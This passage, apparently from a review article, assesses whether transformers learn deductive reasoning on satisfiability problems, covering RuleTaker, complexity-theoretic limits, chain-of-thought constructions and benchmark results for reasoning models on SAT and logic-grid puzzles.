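The GRL results also suggest that hardness was not the main cause, because T5 did well on problems of similar size and difficulty after training on that kind of problem. It scored 98.0 percent on five-variable GRL problems and 95.4 percent on seven-variable ones. GRL tests satisfiability and RuleTaker tests entailment, but the two tasks are closely related, and the GRL problems also came from the critical region.

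A standard way to tell whether a failure comes from the training data or the model is to train the model on a few examples from the new test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, reason that the original training data had a gap if this restores accuracy on the new test without harming it on the old one, and that the weakness is in the model if accuracy stays low. They tried this on tests that add distractions to pairs of sentences. One model recovered over 90 percent of its lost accuracy after training on 100 examples with extra negation words, but extra training barely helped with spelling errors.

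Richardson and Sabharwal report no such test for Hard RuleTaker, so we don't know how much of the drop comes from hardness. Their point about RuleTaker still holds, because a model that had learned to reason with rules in general would not lose nearly 40 points when the rules were sampled differently. But the drop can't show that transformers are unable to learn the harder problems.

### "Far from learning" an algorithm

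Richardson and Sabharwal write that, with enough training data, transformers are "surprisingly robust" on the new problems and show "some degree of scale-invariance", but remain "far from learning robust deductive reasoning algorithms". In their closing remarks, they are more pessimistic and refer to "little ability" to generalise to larger problems. The results support either emphasis, depending on whether one looks at problems with 30 variables or 50.

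A correct algorithm for satisfiability gives the right answer at any problem size if it has enough time and memory. T5 got more than a tenth of the twelve-variable problems wrong, which is enough to show that it didn't meet this standard. It is harder to show that T5 was *far* from such an algorithm, because other limits could have caused its decline on larger problems.

Text length is one possible reason the models did worse on larger problems. By Crawford and Auton's formula, a problem from the critical region has about 92 rules at 20 variables and 217 at 50. At seven words per rule, that makes about 640 and 1,500 words, both more than the 512 tokens of T5's longest pre-training texts. T5 can accept longer texts because it encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute positions, which Richardson and Sabharwal give as an advantage of using it, but it may still process them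 poorly. The number of variables and the length of the text grew together in their experiment, so the results can't separate the two effects. Repeating the rules of a 12-variable problem until the text is as long as a 50-variable one could test the effect of length alone, since repetition doesn't change the answer.

Madusanka and colleagues saw a similar decline where the logic is much easier. One of their problem sets uses only simple sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", and efficient algorithms can decide whether such sentences are consistent. T5-large scored 88.3 percent on problems of familiar size, 75.0 percent on larger ones with up to 20 nouns, and 71.3 percent on those with more. They conclude that the models had failed to learn the rules of inference, and describe Richardson and Sabharwal's 2022 results on scale as equivalent. Since the decline also occurs on easy logic,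 the computational hardness of 3-SAT can't be its only cause. The larger problems were also longer, and Madusanka and colleagues suggest elsewhere that long inputs make such tasks harder for transformers.

Another possible cause is the training signal, since T5 learned only from the labels "sat" and "unsat", with no solutions or proofs to imitate. However, a network called NeuroSAT learned to search from the same kind of label. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained it on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. When it answered "satisfiable", they could usually read a satisfying assignment out of its internal state. NeuroSAT also solved a quarter of the satisfiable problems with 200 variables when it ran for four times as many steps as in training, but fewer than a tenth with the original number of steps.

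NeuroSAT had two advantages over T5. Its input was a graph of variables and clauses, so clause order and variable names made no difference. It also repeated the same operation as often as needed, so larger problems could get more computation. T5 passes its input through a fixed number of layers before answering, with nowhere to record a guess, note a contradiction and try again. The larger GRL problems need more of these steps than the training problems did. NeuroSAT's results suggest that T5's limit on computation mattered more than the yes-or-no labels, but no experiment in the 2022 paper tests this.

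Good accuracy on larger problems wouldn't have shown that T5 had learned an algorithm either. Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, trained a network on 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables at the phase transition, half of them satisfiable. It classified 81 percent of formulas with 600 variables correctly, in time proportional to the length of the formula, while the best solvers take hours on problems of that size. Since its predictions were quick but wrong about one time in five, the network had probably learned statistical signs of satisfiability that carry over to larger formulas, rather than a deductive procedure. T5's 80.7 percent on hard 20-variable problems could come from similar signs, so this is weak evidence that it had learned even part of an algorithm.

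Richardson and Sabharwal limit their claim to models "trained in the standard paradigm", which here means fine-tuning a model to answer directly. As a next step, they suggest designs that break a problem into smaller ones.

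## Do theory and later experiments bear out the paper's conclusion?

Theory and later experiments mostly bear out the paper's conclusion for models that answer at once. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering have since done much better on similar problems, which theory partly explains, but in most tests their accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

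In 2023, Sabharwal and William Merrill proved that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in one pass can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Threshold circuits include gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

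Transformers can go beyond this limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, cite a second result by Merrill and Sabharwal. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve every problem in P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms.

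Neither kind of transformer can solve 3-SAT at every size unless P = NP. Running a transformer for polynomially many steps takes polynomial time, so a transformer that solved every 3-SAT problem this way would be a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

The limit on one-pass models also applies to much easier logic. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, cite a 2024 proof that transformers without written steps can't solve 2-SAT or Horn-SAT in general unless the smaller complexity classes L and NL are equal, which is also an open question. Horn-SAT covers rules such as "if A and B then C", and unit propagation alone can solve it. So a one-pass model would fail even on chains of forced conclusions like those in RuleTaker if the chains could grow without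 limit.

These theorems concern problems whose size can grow without limit, so they don't explain why T5 failed at 20 to 50 variables. For any fixed size, a shallow circuit can check every assignment at the same time. Checking each rule against each assignment takes about 250,000 checks with 12 variables and 60 rules, about 96 million with 20 variables and 92 rules, and more than 200 million billion with 50 variables and 217 rules. This method is infeasible at 50 variables, but the theorems don't rule out a more efficient one for that size.

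The theorems also concern the hardest possible formulas, while the test used random ones, and Hazra and colleagues warn that worst-case bounds give little information about average cases. Finally, the theorems are about what some setting of a model's weights could compute, not whether training finds that setting.

### A transformer built to backtrack

Pan and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes out its steps can decide 3-SAT if the maximum problem size is fixed in advance. For any number of variables p, they constructed a seven-layer transformer that decides every 3-SAT formula with up to p variables by writing out a DPLL search.

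For p variables, their construction represents each clause as a list of 2p numbers, one for each variable and one for its negation. A second list marks which variables and negations the current guesses have not made false. Multiplying the two lists place by place and adding the results gives the number of ways left to satisfy the clause. If the total is zero, there is a conflict. If it is one, the remaining variable or negation must be made true if it isn't already. The transformer does this for all clauses at once, then writes a guess, a forced value or an instruction to backtrack.

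In the worst case, Pan and colleagues' model needs up to p × 2ᵖ⁺¹ steps for a formula with p variables, which is about 42 million steps for 20 variables. In practice, unit propagation removes most of the search, and the random formulas they tested took no more than about 485 steps at that size. The finished model made no mistakes on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas with 4 to 20 variables.

They then trained ordinary transformers, with 70 and 160 million parameters, on 500,000 formulas and written traces of the search. On new formulas with 11 to 15 variables, the models were at least 99.1 percent accurate, compared with T5's 88.3 percent on twelve-variable food problems. The comparison is loose, because these models read formulas in a standard notation instead of English and had more training examples. But the models' accuracy also stayed high when the test formulas came from a different sampling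 method, the kind of change that had caused BERT's accuracy to collapse on simpler rules.

Accuracy still dropped sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training. Pan and colleagues shuffled the variable names so that the models saw all 20 during training, so unfamiliar names can't explain the drop, but longer texts could, as with T5. The result still supports Richardson and Sabharwal more strongly than their own experiment did, because these models were trained on every step of a correct algorithm, not just the answers as T5 was, and still didn't learn a version that worked at larger sizes.

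### Harder fragments of English

In a study that first appeared in 2024, Madusanka and colleagues applied the critical-region method to five fragments of English. They sampled problems where the chance of satisfiability was between 0.35 and 0.65, and trained T5-large on 120,000 problems from each fragment. They also trained one model on all five sets together. The table gives T5's accuracy in percent. The last column is for models trained on problems with at most 16 nouns and verbs and tested on problems with about 20 or more.

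| Example sentence | Complexity | Trained on one fragment | Trained on all five | Larger problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some non-artist is not a beekeeper | NL-complete | 88.3 | 86.7 | 71.3 |
| Every artist who is not a musician is a writer | NP-complete | 80.7 | 85.0 | 71.2 |
| Every carpenter admires some writer | EXPTIME-complete | 79.5 | 83.7 | 68.9 |
| Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician | EXPTIME-complete | 75.1 | 83.3 | 68.5 |
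| Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him | NEXPTIME-complete | 70.1 | 82.2 | 58.0 |

In the worst case, problems in EXPTIME take exponential time, and those in NEXPTIME are believed to be harder. Accuracy only roughly followed this order. It differed by 4.4 points between the two EXPTIME-complete fragments but fell by only 1.2 points from NP to EXPTIME. Madusanka and colleagues attribute the larger gap to more complicated sentences.

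Training on all five fragments shrank the range of scores across them from 18 points to under 5. The model's score on the hardest fragment rose 12 points although it saw no more examples of that fragment, so most of the original deficit didn't come from the fragment's complexity class. On the larger problems, the model did about equally well on the NL-complete and NP-complete fragments. Even these problems were small enough that a close match between scores and worst-case complexity would have been surprising.

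Without any training on the task, only GPT-4 (March 2023) did reasonably better than guessing; ChatGPT (2022) and Llama 2 (2023) did not.

### Reasoning models

From late 2024, several companies released reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Richardson and Sabharwal helped test some of the first on *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. They co-wrote the paper with Peter Clark, who also worked on RuleTaker, and others.

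Each puzzle has two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as the occupant's name or favourite drink. Clues such as "The person who likes milk is Eric" determine a single solution. To make a puzzle, a program starts from a random solution, lists clues that fit it, and removes clues while a SAT solver confirms that the solution is still unique. With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)ᴹ possible grids, from 4 for the smallest puzzles to more than 10¹⁷ for the largest. Lin and colleagues also counted Z3's conflicts, as the 2022 paper did.

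A model had to fill in every cell correctly, so guessing would score almost nothing on any but the smallest puzzles. These are the percentages solved, by number of possible grids:

| Model | Released | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | January 2025 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
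| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Most models struggled with puzzles that took Z3 more than about 20 conflicts to solve. The early version of o1 wrote roughly 400 tokens of reasoning per conflict up to that point, but its output levelled off above 30 conflicts.

Generating more text alone didn't close the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o 128 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. GPT-4o used about 70,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 5,000 for o1, yet solved only 7.0 percent of the largest puzzles. This fits the theory, in which the gain comes from steps that build on one another. But o1 was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer chains.

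Hazra and colleagues returned to random 3-SAT, with at most ten variables, and presented each formula as a list of diners' likes and dislikes. They asked each model to choose dishes that would satisfy everyone or to report that no choice would. Four ordinary models, released between May 2024 and February 2025, did well away from the phase transition, but their accuracy fell to about 10 percent in the critical region. That figure isn't comparable with the 50 percent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, because the task was to find a solution. DeepSeek R1 did better in the critical region than any of those four did on easy problems.

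One of the four was DeepSeek V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1. The two share an architecture, so R1's advantage must come from that training and the longer reasoning it produced. The prompts asked all the models to think step by step, so asking for steps was not enough to match R1's performance.

R1's written reasoning resembled a tree search. It guessed values, worked out their consequences, and backtracked when it found a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o's reasoning showed no backtracking. R1 also made errors that a solver would not. It missed one clause out of 48, kept using a guess it had withdrawn, and sometimes stopped before trying every branch. Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 had learned the underlying reasoning, though incompletely. Their evidence for how R1 searched comes from reading selected traces, so it is weaker than their evidence for its higher accuracy.

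### The bias towards "satisfiable"

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) found that ordinary accuracy can hide a model's failure. They gave twelve models random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables. Most models were nearly always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and nearly always wrong at 5 or more, because they called almost every formula satisfiable.

To expose this bias, they built pairs of formulas by taking an unsatisfiable formula and changing one literal or deleting one clause until a solver found the result satisfiable. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both formulas right. One that always answers "satisfiable" would be 50 percent accurate but have a pair score of zero, while random guessing would give a pair score of 25 percent. Counting clauses doesn't help either, since the two formulas differ by at most one clause.

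Most ordinary models had pair scores below 0.2 on formulas with 25 or more variables, although their accuracy was near 50 percent. They scored worse on pairs than coin flips would because they tended to give both formulas in a pair the same answer. The prompt may also have lowered their scores. It asked for a step-by-step method but also for an output with "no extra explanation", which left models without hidden reasoning little room to write out intermediate steps.

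GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, scored 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50. At 50, only about 20 percent of its runs finished before a time limit. If Zhang, Chen and Chen had counted unfinished runs as wrong, the score couldn't have exceeded about 0.2, so the 0.35 must cover only finished runs. If they used their usual 70 pairs, the score is based on at most about 14 of them. GPT-5 had serious trouble at this size, but 0.35 is a poor estimate of how often it would succeed with more time. The unsatisfiable formulas were also unusual, because most random formulas with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, as these had, are satisfiable.

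The same bias appears in puzzles written as stories. In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned 2,100 formulas into short scenarios, such as musicians choosing which genres to perform, and barred models from using tools. On the longest puzzles, GPT-4o got 81.1 percent of the satisfiable ones and 18.9 percent of the unsatisfiable ones right, an average of 50 percent, which is exactly chance. The reasoning model o4-mini (April 2025) showed a milder bias, with 91.1 and 65.0 percent.

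Pairing would also have helped to show whether T5 defaulted to "unsat" on its largest problems.

### Changes that keep the meaning

A solver's answer doesn't depend on how a problem is worded or how its clauses are ordered. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested whether models are similarly stable. They used 2-SAT, so computational hardness can't explain the models' errors. Among other tests, they reordered clauses, renamed variables and added clauses that don't affect the answer. They report that accuracy changed abruptly when they altered a problem's logical structure, even when surface features such as length stayed fixed.

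In one family of problems, the contradiction comes from a loop of implications in which one chain of rules makes A false if it is true, and another makes A true if it is false. Qwen3-Next 80B (September 2025) recognised all the contradictions in problems with 5 clauses and 76.7 percent of those in problems with 100. GPT-OSS 120B (August 2025) fell from 91.7 to 40.0 percent over the same range. Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), which is not a reasoning model, recognised none at 5 clauses.

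A second family contains only satisfiable problems, and the models had to supply a satisfying assignment. The slides for their ICML 2026 talk, *Structural reasoning — or surface-level sensitivity?*, give the results for problems with 50 clauses. GPT-OSS answered "satisfiable" every time, but its assignment satisfied the problem in only 8.3 percent of cases. A correct answer was therefore poor evidence that the model had found a solution.

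Zhang, Chen and Chen made a larger change that also preserves the answer by translating their formulas into vertex cover, the problem of choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27. Some of that drop probably comes from the problem's size, because the usual translation turns such a formula into a network of more than 300 points. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 also searched less systematically when they worded the problem as diners' preferences than when they gave it the bare formula, so English wording still seemed to matter for early reasoning models.

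### Newer models and outside solvers

More recent scores are higher. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) tests two models released in 2026 on 525 SATBench puzzles and reports 92.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 93.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. These scores measure unaided reasoning only if the models had no access to code or solvers.

SATBench is also a weak test of the 2022 paper's claim. Its puzzles average about 36 variables but only 21 clauses, a ratio far below the critical region for random 3-SAT. Its unsatisfiable puzzles must therefore come from other kinds of formulas, and many may need little search. On SATBench as a whole, DeepSeek V3 scored 84.0 percent and R1 scored 87.5 percent, a much smaller gap than Hazra and colleagues found near the phase transition.

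OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so none of these figures describes the best systems of December 2026. GPT-5, o1 and R1 are all more than a year old.

A language model can also avoid the search by passing the problem to a program. Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, to translate puzzles into code for standard solvers, which then did the deduction. It scored 97.2 percent on the same SATBench puzzles, and its formula was logically equivalent to the original in 94.0 percent of cases. This method is better for anyone who needs the right answer, but its success doesn't count against Richardson and Sabharwal's conclusion, which was about what a transformer learns to do by itself.
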